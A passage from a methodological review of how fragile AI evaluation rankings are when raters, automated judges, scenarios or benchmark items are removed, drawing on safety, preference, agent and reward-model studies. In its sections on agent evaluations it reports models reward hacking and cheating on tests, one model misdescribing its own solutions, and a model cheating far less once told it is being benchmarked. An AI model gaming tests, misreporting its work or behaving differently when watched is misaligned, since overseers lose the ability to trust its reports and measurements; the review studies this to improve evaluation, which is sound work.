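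The two experts disagreed on half the comparisons, so the expert "majority" would often have depended on a rule for ties. Jha's main analysis avoids this by keeping only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. On these, the groups named opposite winners 9.2% of the time, and gave different labels 23.6% of the time if ties count as a label. Both groups' labels still ranked the six models in the same order. On 246 comparisons from MT-bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts named opposite winners 8.5% of the time, again without changing the order.

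The reversals mostly cancelled out. Switching from experts to the crowd moved each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two models swap ranks only if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between their win rates.

Jha used this to estimate the chance that a change of raters would displace at least one model. The estimate assumes that the shifts are independent across models and roughly normally distributed, and that the models are evenly spaced over the same range of win rates. It gives 28% for six models and 86% for ten. Jha regards these as lower bounds for real leaderboards, where models tend to cluster.

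These percentages are rough. Jha also puts the chance that the closest pair would swap at 38%, so the chance that any model moves must be at least 38%, not 28%. The 28% assumes that neighbouring models are 4 points apart, but the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The same calculation with the real gaps gives about 60%. Jha is somewhat reassured that a bootstrap also gave 28%, but the bootstrap used the real gaps and resampled items, not raters, so the match is probably a coincidence. It is still reasonable to expect more swaps when more models share the same range.

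The rule for handling ties could matter more than the choice of raters. Most of the rules Jha tried didn't change the order of the models on the full data, but one hypothetical rule changed the rank of four of the six.

The top model did differ by age group on another general leaderboard, HUMAINE. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over.

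Participants chose their own topics, so the age groups may have asked about different things rather than judged similar answers by different standards. Group sizes also matter. In a subset of the HUMAINE data described in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), the largest ethnic group supplied about 62% of the votes, so removing it would leave little to compare.

HUMAINE also asked people which model did better on "Trust, Ethics & Safety". They called a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when asked for an overall winner. This supports the expectation that ties will be far more common in safety votes than in votes on general quality.

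### Rater disagreement about harm

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents DICES, the best-known dataset for studying raters' views of safety, built from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. It has 350 conversations rated by 123 Americans and 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each from people in India and the US. All the conversations come from one source corpus, so there are no competing models to rank.

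A claim about how often the chatbot is unsafe could still change. Labels from safety experts differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the 350 conversations. Only the expert called the conversation unsafe in 30% of the conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%, so replacing the crowd with the expert raises the unsafe rate by about 26 percentage points. If the maximum acceptable rate fell between the two overall unsafe rates, the chatbot would pass with the crowd's labels and fail with the expert's.

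Even routine quality control can remove part of a rater group. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. By the published counts, 14 of the excluded raters were men, so the filter removed 23% of the men and 8% of the women. It also removed six of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latino and Latina raters. The exclusions may all have been justified, but reporting the conclusion with and without them would show whether they changed it.

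*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images by 637 raters, split roughly equally among 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 pairs, or 0.16% of all ratings, so no single rater could change much, but a whole group could. The researchers drew five ratings per image from one group and five from everyone else, then averaged each set to get a safe or unsafe label. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images on which the two labels differed at least half the time.

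Among 450 images chosen for possible bias or stereotyping, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups of raters each flagged between 24 and 28 (about 5% or 6%) that the rest of the pool would have passed. Most labels stayed the same, and the study doesn't compare image generators, so it can't show whether a ranking of models would reverse. A small difference in labels could decide a close comparison if the disputed images came mostly from one model.

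Raters can disagree widely about individual responses and still produce a stable ranking. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, four raters' median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. Differences in strictness had cancelled out, as they do when raters score the same models, though this ranking was of harm categories rather than models. The raters agreed much less on whether a particular response was harmful. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and raters disputed 143 of 525 labels.

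In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated AI responses, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between responses. Agreement was lowest on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, and the experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. The paper attributes the disagreement to different clinical frameworks, not carelessness, so removing one expert from such a panel could remove a whole approach to treatment. Some developers interviewed by Li and colleagues wanted benchmarks to cover the full range of perspectives. Three raters can't do that, whatever the result of the drop test.

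### How many raters each item needs

Evaluators typically collect three to five ratings per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough by simulating two models from real ratings. Model A's labels came from the same people who supplied the reference labels. Model B's labels came from them too, but the researchers randomly changed 30% of its labels. A good evaluation should detect that B is worse.

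They ran the simulation on DICES in two ways. The first drew raters separately for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one. The second drew one set of raters and kept them for every conversation, so each person's habits carried over. Ignoring those habits, as the first method did, made the evidence look stronger than it was. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 with the first method and 0.045 with the second. When the researchers changed only 20% of B's labels, 25,000 ratings were enough with the first method, but even 50,000 were not enough with the second.

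On most measures, the smallest sufficient budget for DICES worked best with 40 to 100 ratings per conversation. But for social media comments, which raters worked on in batches of 20, one rating per comment was often best, although keeping raters together within their batches raised the required budget from 500 to 2,500 ratings on several measures.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports similar variation across seven datasets. For average error, the smallest sufficient budget worked best with 50 or 100 ratings per item on six datasets and with one rating per item on the seventh. The study treated ratings of different items as independent, so its budgets may be too low for real groups of raters.

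Because model B was worse by design, none of these results shows a real ranking of models reversing. They do suggest caution about removing raters from small panels. When three people rate everything, removing one discards a third of the data, so a reversal reflects the size of the panel as much as the person removed.

### Removing or replacing automated judges

Automated judges are easier to test than people because an evaluator can ask several models to score the same saved responses. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) did this for four models from four companies. The test used 50 medical conversations from HealthBench, a collection published by OpenAI, with roughly the second half of the user's last message deleted. A safe response would acknowledge the missing information, express uncertainty or ask a question, while an unsafe one would answer confidently.

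The four models also served as judges. The table shows the share of each model's responses that each judge considered appropriate.

| Judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 86% | 84% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 78% | 78% | 72% |
| Grok 4.3 | 90% | 67% | 74% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 64% | 74% | 72% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second when it judged itself. Claude ranked it level with Grok, Grok ranked it third, and Gemini ranked it last. The second-place ranking depended on one response out of 50, so it was already fragile to removing prompts.

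The procedure for mean scores applies here too. Grok's lead over GPT-5.5 is −2, 0, 7 and 10 points under the four judges, an average of 3.75. Afrasyab found that dropping any one judge left the order of all four models unchanged. Dropping both the Grok and Gemini judges reverses Grok's lead and puts GPT-5.5 ahead by one point, so the drop count is two judges out of four. This reversal occurs in a real safety evaluation, but it concerns the middle of a ranking that Afrasyab declines to treat as a leaderboard because there were so few conversations.

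Judges may favour models from their own company, but the evidence here is limited. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, Afrasyab found higher scores for same-company models, with a p-value of 0.04. There are only 24 ways to match four judges with four models, so the lowest p-value this test could have produced is 1/24, or about 0.04. For GPT-5.5 alone, the effect was not statistically significant.

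Comparing models fairly requires removing the same judge for all of them. The precaution of excluding each model's own company from judging it gives each model a different set of three judges, so differences in strictness no longer cancel. This exclusion raised GPT-5.5's rate of overconfident answers from 14% under its own judgement to 30%. But GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge, so excluding it made only GPT-5.5's panel stricter.

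Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, replaced judges instead of removing them. They tested whether 20 models, acting as agents with tools, recognised risky situations and avoided harm in 1,249 items. Three models from different companies voted on whether each action was safe. When a judge came from the same company as the model being tested, the researchers replaced it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and compared the results. Replacing a judge avoids the ties that can occur when a panel of three loses a member.

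The four models' safe rates moved by at most 2 points, and every confidence interval for the change included zero. The smallest gap between a frontier model and a general open-weight model was 12.9 points, so the finding that frontier models acted more safely doesn't depend on this choice. The order among frontier models might depend on it, because their rates of unsafe action all fell between 5.4% and 7.4% when a safe way to complete the task existed.

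*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes a cheaper check, in which a second judge, GPT-4o, rescored 250 responses spread evenly over five models and five ways of wording requests. The researchers concluded that their main rates didn't depend on the original judge. They also tried a program that looks for set phrases, but it labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the harmful ones. A bad enough replacement judge will change almost any conclusion, so researchers should first check that a replacement agrees reasonably well with people.

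### What a panel of judges can miss

Removing one judge at a time reveals nothing about errors that all the judges share. Two independent clinicians rated 50 of the responses in Afrasyab's study and considered 52% and 70% appropriate. The four automated judges accepted between 66% and 84% of the same responses. On 31 responses that every automated judge accepted, the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter. Removing judges from this panel would make it look stable while its rates stayed well above that clinician's. (The two clinicians also differed by 18 points, perhaps because one expected a doctor to clarify before advising and the other accepted conditional advice.)

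Jha also found that three automated judges from two companies each agreed with crowd workers more often than with experts, by between 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points. Adding a fourth judge with the same tendency would make the panel's results more consistent without bringing them closer to the experts'.

Changing a judge's instructions may not help much. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they could use new information but mostly kept their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from their existing assumptions. Rastogi and colleagues tried to imitate missing groups of raters by telling a small language model which gender, age group and ethnicity to represent. The correlation between its ratings and those of real people in the group rose from about 0.02 to 0.23, which is still far too low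 for the model to replace them.

An automated judge's verdicts also depend on response order and output format. When Jha swapped the order of two responses, the three judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of comparisons. Changing only the output format changed one judge's verdict on more than half of 500 items. It makes sense to treat each combination of model, instructions, response order and output format as a separate judge and to leave each one out in turn, ideally for each criterion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) had six judges give separate verdicts on criteria such as refusal, safety and warnings, so a reader with those verdicts could see which criterion a fragile result depends on.

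Even closely related automated judges can label the same samples differently. On BeaverTails, a collection of safety labels, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* found that pairs of language models, including pairs from the same model family, disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples. Like other label errors, these disagreements affect a comparison between evaluated models only if they favour one of them.

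### Data that don't allow the test

Researchers can't remove individual raters from many public datasets, because the makers combined the ratings before release. Pandita and colleagues note that public benchmarks often omit the persistent identifiers that link one person's ratings across items. Jha tried to extend the study of experts and crowd workers to two more preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and PRISM, but could use neither.

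| Data | Ratings available | What removing raters can test |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, 350 conversations | All 123 raters on every conversation, with identifiers | How often the chatbot was unsafe |
| Images rated by 30 demographic groups | 20 to 30 groups per image | Which images count as unsafe |
| MultiPref | Two experts and two crowd workers per comparison | The order of six models |
| HUMAINE | One participant per conversation, with demographic details | The order of 28 models, but raters and topics change together |
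| PRISM | One participant per conversation | Nothing that separates raters from their conversations |
| HelpSteer2 | Combined scores only | Nothing |

None of the human datasets in the table has both many identifiable raters per item and several models compared on safety. DICES has many raters per item but no models to compare, while MultiPref has six models but only four raters per comparison. To test a safety ranking based on many human raters per item, researchers would need new data or the release of individual ratings that evaluators already hold.

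## Removing whole scenarios or tasks from small agent evaluations

An agent evaluation puts a model in a setting where it can act, such as a code repository or a simulated office, and records what it does over many steps. Building such a setting takes far more work than writing a prompt, so evaluators often build a few dozen and run each many times. The number of runs can then make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

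*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs of hacking exercises for cheating. The runs cover 22 models, three versions of the prompt and only 23 exercises. Each model tried each exercise once under each prompt, so a single exercise makes up 4.3% of a model's results. Running each of these combinations ten times would have produced over 15,000 runs, but still only 23 exercises.

How much repetition helps depends on how similarly a model behaves each time it meets the same scenario. If two runs of one scenario have a correlation of ρ, then *m* runs of each of *S* scenarios are worth about

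S · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent runs. With 25 scenarios, 40 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 runs are worth about 49. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they are worth 25.

Cheating can be concentrated in a few environments. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in roughly 10% of runs on average on a benchmark still in development. The rate was close to zero in almost every environment, and only two had a substantial number of cheating runs. Removing those two would nearly eliminate the model's measured cheating. It could hardly reverse the finding that Fable 5.2 cheats less than Claude Opus 5.5 (about 30%), because Opus 5.5's rate could not be much lower than Fable 5.2's near-zero rate.

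### Choosing the unit and counting removals

All runs of a scenario share its instructions, its tools and usually its grader. Scenarios set in the same environment may also share files and software, so one bug can affect them all. The unit to remove should therefore be the largest group that a single fault or oddity could plausibly affect, which might be the scenario, the environment or a whole family of tasks.

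If the score gives every scenario equal weight, sorting is enough to find the exact drop count, as it was for the coding prompts that Anthropic ran ten times each. An evaluator can sort the scenarios by the rival's cheating rate minus the leader's, then remove them from the largest difference down until the rival ranks ahead. To remove whole environments, the evaluator can sort them by the sum of their scenarios' differences, or by the average difference if the score averages within environments first. With unequal weights, trying every combination is easiest, since 11 environments have only 2,047 possible sets to remove.

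### The Gray Swan tracker

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times.

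In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 has 4.1%. The tracker defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, "mean of 25 scenarios". If this means a simple average, each scenario can contribute at most 4 points to the difference between two models, so a single scenario could account for Astra's entire 3.3-point lead over Fable. This would happen if Fable's cheating rate were 82.5 points higher than Astra's in that scenario and the two models had the same average rate across the other 24.

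The averages don't show whether one scenario does. They do show that Fable 5.2 cheated in at least two scenarios, because its rates add up to 102.5 points and one scenario can supply at most 100. Both of the following invented patterns match the published averages, assuming 40 runs per scenario:

| Pattern | Fable 5.2 cheats in | Astra cheats in | Drop count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 90% of runs in one scenario, 12.5% in another | 20% of runs in a third scenario | 1 |
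| Spread out | 5% of runs in 20 scenarios, 2.5% in another | 5% of runs in the other four scenarios | 17 |

In the concentrated pattern, removing one scenario reverses the order of the two models, leaving Fable 5.2 at 0.5% and Astra at 0.8%. Reversing the order by removing individual runs would require removing 36 of the two models' 2,000 runs, all from that scenario.

Published averages are still enough to calculate a lower bound on the drop count, because the removed scenarios must together contribute more than the total gap, and each can contribute at most 4 points.

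| Model with the lower rate | Model with the higher rate | Gap in points | Drop count is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) | 0.3 | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | 3.3 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 3.9 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) | 10.0 | 3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | 50.1 | 13 |
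| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 62.0 | 16 |

Reversing Astra's lead over Grok 4.7 would require removing more than half of the scenarios. The order among the best models could be much more fragile, or just as solid. Removing whole environments weakens the bounds further. With 25 scenarios spread over 11 environments, at least one environment has three or more, and three scenarios can contribute up to 12 points. A single environment could therefore account for the 10-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.

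Faisal also reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same 4.1% average as Fable 5.2. Just 140 independent runs would give an interval about that wide, however many runs Gray Swan made.

According to Faisal, the tracker's data are free to download for each model and environment, so anyone can replace these environment-level bounds with actual counts. It is harder to judge whether an influential scenario is fair, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. Reading the runs can change that judgment. When peralice skimmed the runs marked as cheating on the other benchmark, the grader seemed to have made mistakes, but a closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own solutions.

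### Two benchmarks behind a seven-point fall

Removing whole task families can reverse a result that looks safe at the level of single items. Gringras's study of scaffolds provides a published case. Map-reduce, the task-splitting scaffold, had a drop fraction of about 7% for single items. Its overall effect was a fall of 7.3 points in safe responses, but the changes differed greatly by benchmark:

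| Benchmark | What it tests | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | −19.3 points |
| BBQ | Avoiding social bias | About −8 points |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | +0.4 points, not significant |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusing the right requests | Improved |

Removing TruthfulQA shrinks the overall fall to about 1.5 points, calculated from the published rates. Also removing BBQ turns the fall into an improvement, so the drop count is two of the four benchmarks.

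Half the benchmarks is too large a share of the data for this to count as fragility, but the result shows that "map-reduce makes models less safe" is a claim about truthfulness and bias questions. A developer worried mainly about refusals could draw the opposite conclusion. Gringras cautions that "safe" means something different on each benchmark and estimates the reliability of the combined score at 0.251, where 1 would be perfect. The 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, which Gringras considers too wide to base a deployment decision on the combined score.

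### How much METR's time horizons depend on long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon measures ability rather than safety, but *How to game the METR plot* complains that AI safety researchers have made huge changes to their forecasts and research priorities because of it.

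Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task with t equal to h has a 50% chance of success.

Influence scores show why a few tasks can matter so much. Suppose b is 1, so that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, and suppose it stays at 1 after a removal. Take a task near the horizon that the model completed every time, although the curve gave it a 50% chance. Removing it lowers the natural logarithm of h by about

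0.5 / (sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks)

where p is a task's fitted chance of success. Tasks that the model almost always or almost never completes add very little to the sum. If 20 tasks near the horizon contribute 0.2 each and the rest contribute nothing, the sum is 4 and the removal shortens the horizon by about 12%. With only ten such tasks it would be about 22%. Hundreds of one-minute tasks can't do much to pin down the horizon of a model that works for hours.

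*How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original suite, the range in which the best models progressed during 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The intervals for recent models became much narrower, and the estimates changed too, mainly because of the changed tasks and random variation between runs. This revision is the closest thing to a removal test in METR's documents, though METR chose the new tasks to improve the suite, not to overturn a result.

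In March, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks often makes its time horizon estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The suite still had no task longer than 30 hours. Easy tasks also affect the estimates, because failures on them flatten the fitted logistic curve. Reasonable alternatives to that curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time by up to 100%.

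Removing a few tasks can greatly change the estimate for a single model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She attributes the wide interval to the shortage of very long tasks and the fact that the model could already do most of the suite. When a model completes nearly everything, only a few failures on the longest tasks keep the fitted horizon finite, just as a single lost vote can keep a Bradley-Terry score finite. This probably explains why the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

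The intervals do take the grouping of tasks into account. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of the March note, METR resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts. That measures the effect of drawing different tasks at random. Two outside reanalyses changed other parts of the calculation:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. On the same number of tasks and 26 models, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.
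- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treated the human times as uncertain, which widened the intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The time it takes the horizon to double moved by less than 10% in every variation.

Errors in the human times therefore affect a claim about the trend less than a claim about one model's horizon. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one possible source of such an error, which is that METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

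Neither reanalysis searches for the set of tasks whose removal would most weaken its conclusion. Such a search would take little compute, because each curve has only two parameters, and it should remove whole task families. It would also help to report the results separately for the claims that the horizon is above five hours and that it is below 20 hours, because removing successes on long tasks could undermine the first claim, while removing failures could undermine the second.

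METR has since moved beyond the 228 tasks with a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Having more long tasks should make the estimates depend less on any one of them, but the human times for such tasks are more often guesses.

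### Choices that every item shares

Every item shares the question format, just as it shares the wording of the judge's instructions, so no removal can test either.

Gringras tested the effect of format on 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. Five models answered both versions directly and through a scaffold, which showed the full question to three workers and merged their answers. This gave 4,400 responses. Scores were safer on the open-ended versions, by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the open-ended scores were 9.2 points lower.

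On the 70 sycophancy questions, the format also decided which model came first:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 leads Opus 4.6 by 15 percentage points in one format and trails it by 15 in the other. These results contradict each other, even though both would easily pass the 1% threshold in a drop test. Each percentage comes from 140 responses, so the leader is ahead by 21 responses, and removing one question can reduce that lead by at most two. Reversing the order in either format would require removing between 11 and 22 of the 70 questions (16% to 31%), if it is possible at all.

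A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the models behave differently in the two formats. Whether the format or the scoring caused the difference matters little to someone relying on the published ranking, because both apply to every item and removing items wouldn't reveal the effect of either.

Scaffolds can reorder models in the same way. In the main study, GPT-5.2 scored 73.4% without a scaffold and Llama 4 scored 67.0%. Reversing that lead would require removing about 170 of some 2,600 items. Under map-reduce, Llama 4 led GPT-5.2 by 1.4 points. It rose from last place to second among the five models that Gringras scored on all four benchmarks. Much of the shift came from the sycophancy questions, on which Llama 4 gained 18.8 points and Opus 4.6 lost 16.8.

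Part of the loss came from the software's implementation of map-reduce, which rarely passed the answer options on to the workers when it split up a multiple-choice question. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none.

A single line in the prompt can have a similar effect. In one environment, peralice added a sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative. In Kouremetis's study, stricter instructions against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5% across the 22 models, although they made four of the models cheat more.

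Testing for this kind of dependence requires repeating the evaluation with a different format, scaffold or prompt, which takes far more work than removing data. Choices made during the analysis are easier to vary. Gringras used a *specification curve*, which repeats the analysis under many combinations of reasonable choices, such as which benchmarks to include and how to treat unreadable answers. The harm from map-reduce was statistically significant in all 18 combinations of the main curve. A third scaffold, in which a second agent criticises the first one's answer, appeared to cause a significant fall of 0.8 points in the main analysis. But in a broader exploratory curve of 384 combinations, 74.2% showed a significant improvement.

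## Testing comparisons between preference models

A preference model, more often called a *reward model*, takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or an automated judge picked the better one. They use the Bradley-Terry model, except that a neural network computes each score from the text. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more likely.

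Developers then train a chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, or use the reward model to pick the best of several drafts. If the reward model scores harmful responses too highly, it can make the chatbot less safe.

To compare two reward models, an evaluator gives both the same labelled prompts and counts how often each model gives its highest score to the response labelled as correct. The main score is usually an average over several subsets, one of which covers safety.

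A drop test on such a comparison can remove items from the test set, which leaves both reward models unchanged and shows whether their ranking would hold on a slightly different benchmark. It can also remove preferences from the training set, which changes the models and shows whether the ranking would hold with slightly different training data. No published study appears to have reversed such a comparison with a worst-case removal of either kind.

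### Two items out of 1,865

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. Researchers still use it, for example in *RM-OPD* (October 2026), a paper on training reward models. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on those. The overall score is the unweighted mean of six subset scores, so an item in a small subset counts for more than an item in a large one.

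The table shows QRM-Gemma-2-27B and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which placed eighth and ninth in the published standings. The last column is calculated from their scores.

| Subset | Items | Weight of one item in the overall score | QRM | INF-ORM | QRM's lead in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 0.035 points | 78.5% | 74.1% | 21 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 0.104 points | 37.2% | 41.9% | −7.5 |
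| Math | 183 | 0.091 points | 70.0% | 69.9% | About 0 |
| Safety | 450 | 0.037 points | 95.8% | 96.4% | −3 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 0.034 points | 95.4% | 90.3% | 25 |
| Ties (several correct answers) | 102 | About 0.163 points | 83.2 | 86.2 | Scored differently |
| Overall | 1,865 | | 76.7 | 76.5 | |

(The half item probably reflects partial credit for a model that gave the correct response and a wrong one the same score.)

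An item in Ties, the smallest subset, weighs 4.9 times as much as one in Focus, the largest. This ratio is approximate because the Ties score also depends on the size of the gaps between a model's scores. Among the five subsets scored by plain accuracy, the largest ratio is 3.1, for an instruction-following item compared with a Focus item.

QRM's overall lead is about 0.19 points before rounding. Removing an instruction-following item that only QRM got right lowers the lead by 0.11 points. If at least two such items exist, removing two reverses the order, so the drop count is at most two, or 0.1% of the benchmark. This is a calculation from published scores, not a published drop test.

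The averaging rule causes most of this fragility. With a plain average over the 1,763 items outside Ties, QRM would lead by about 36 items, so reversing the order would take about 36 removals.

First place is more secure. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1 and the runner-up, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, scores 82.1. Reversing that lead would take at most about 20 removals (1.1%), all from the instruction-following subset, if that subset has at least that many items that Skywork's model got right and LMUnit got wrong.

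Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page describes released item-level results for 188 models on 1,824 items, which could be used to replace these bounds with exact counts. A search using these results could also remove items in groups. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they were built from, so one sensible group would be all the items whose correct response came from the same language model.

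Larger collections of benchmarks can weight items far more unevenly. *RM-OPD* averages 16 subsets equally, and by its counts an item from RewardBench 2's math subset has 39 times the weight of one from the safety subset of RMB, another benchmark. The averaging rule may also have determined which model ranked higher in a published comparison on JudgeBench, a benchmark for automated judges. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, zhilin123 reports that a Skywork reward model scored slightly below OpenAI's o3-mini-high when Skywork's developers averaged over categories. Using JudgeBench's official average over items, zhilin123 measured 82% for the Skywork model, above the 80.9% listed for o3-mini-high. The two Skywork scores come from separate measurements, though, so the averaging rule may not explain the whole difference.

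*IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score videos, reports that rankings changed when the researchers excluded ties instead of counting them as errors. One model, which had no preference on 21% of the pairs, rose from seventh place to second. Another, which had almost no ties, fell from second to fifth. Excluding ties removes different pairs for each model, so this isn't a drop test.

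### The safety subset

QRM scores higher than INF-ORM overall, but INF-ORM leads on safety, with 434 correct items to QRM's 431. Reversing the safety order takes the removal of four items, or 0.9% of that subset, if QRM got at least one item right that INF-ORM got wrong. Among the 21 models in the published table, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 has the highest safety score but ranks 15th overall. It got 436 safety items right, one more than the model ranked first overall, so removing two items would drop it from first place on safety.

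Some safety items are open to dispute. In one, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the response labeled correct is a refusal. A developer who prefers that the chatbot give careful advice could reasonably leave that item out, and a handful of similar decisions could change the order of the top models in the safety ranking.

Malik and colleagues describe each item in the safety subset as one response that declines the request and three that comply, so a reward model that always ranked refusals first would get a perfect score. A high safety score may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to favor refusals. Removing items can't fix this problem, because every item has this format.

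A larger safety gap can also have a doubtful cause. Claude Opus 4 and INF-ORM both score 76.5 overall, but INF-ORM leads on safety by 96.4% to 89.5%. Reversing that lead would take about 32 removals (7%). Malik and colleagues note that commercial models' safety filters may have blocked some of these requests. If blocked requests counted as errors for Claude, filtering alone could account for many of the 32 items. Removing every blocked item at once would test this.

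An overall average can also hide a large drop in safety accuracy. *VERA* (2026) describes a method for adapting language models that act as judges. After adaptation, a 14-billion-parameter judge's average on RewardBench 2 rose from 67.06% to 67.35%, while its safety accuracy fell from 81.09% to 57.29%. The gain in the average is equivalent to fewer than three instruction-following items, and the drop in safety accuracy to about 107 safety items. Removing a few items could therefore erase the gain but not the drop.

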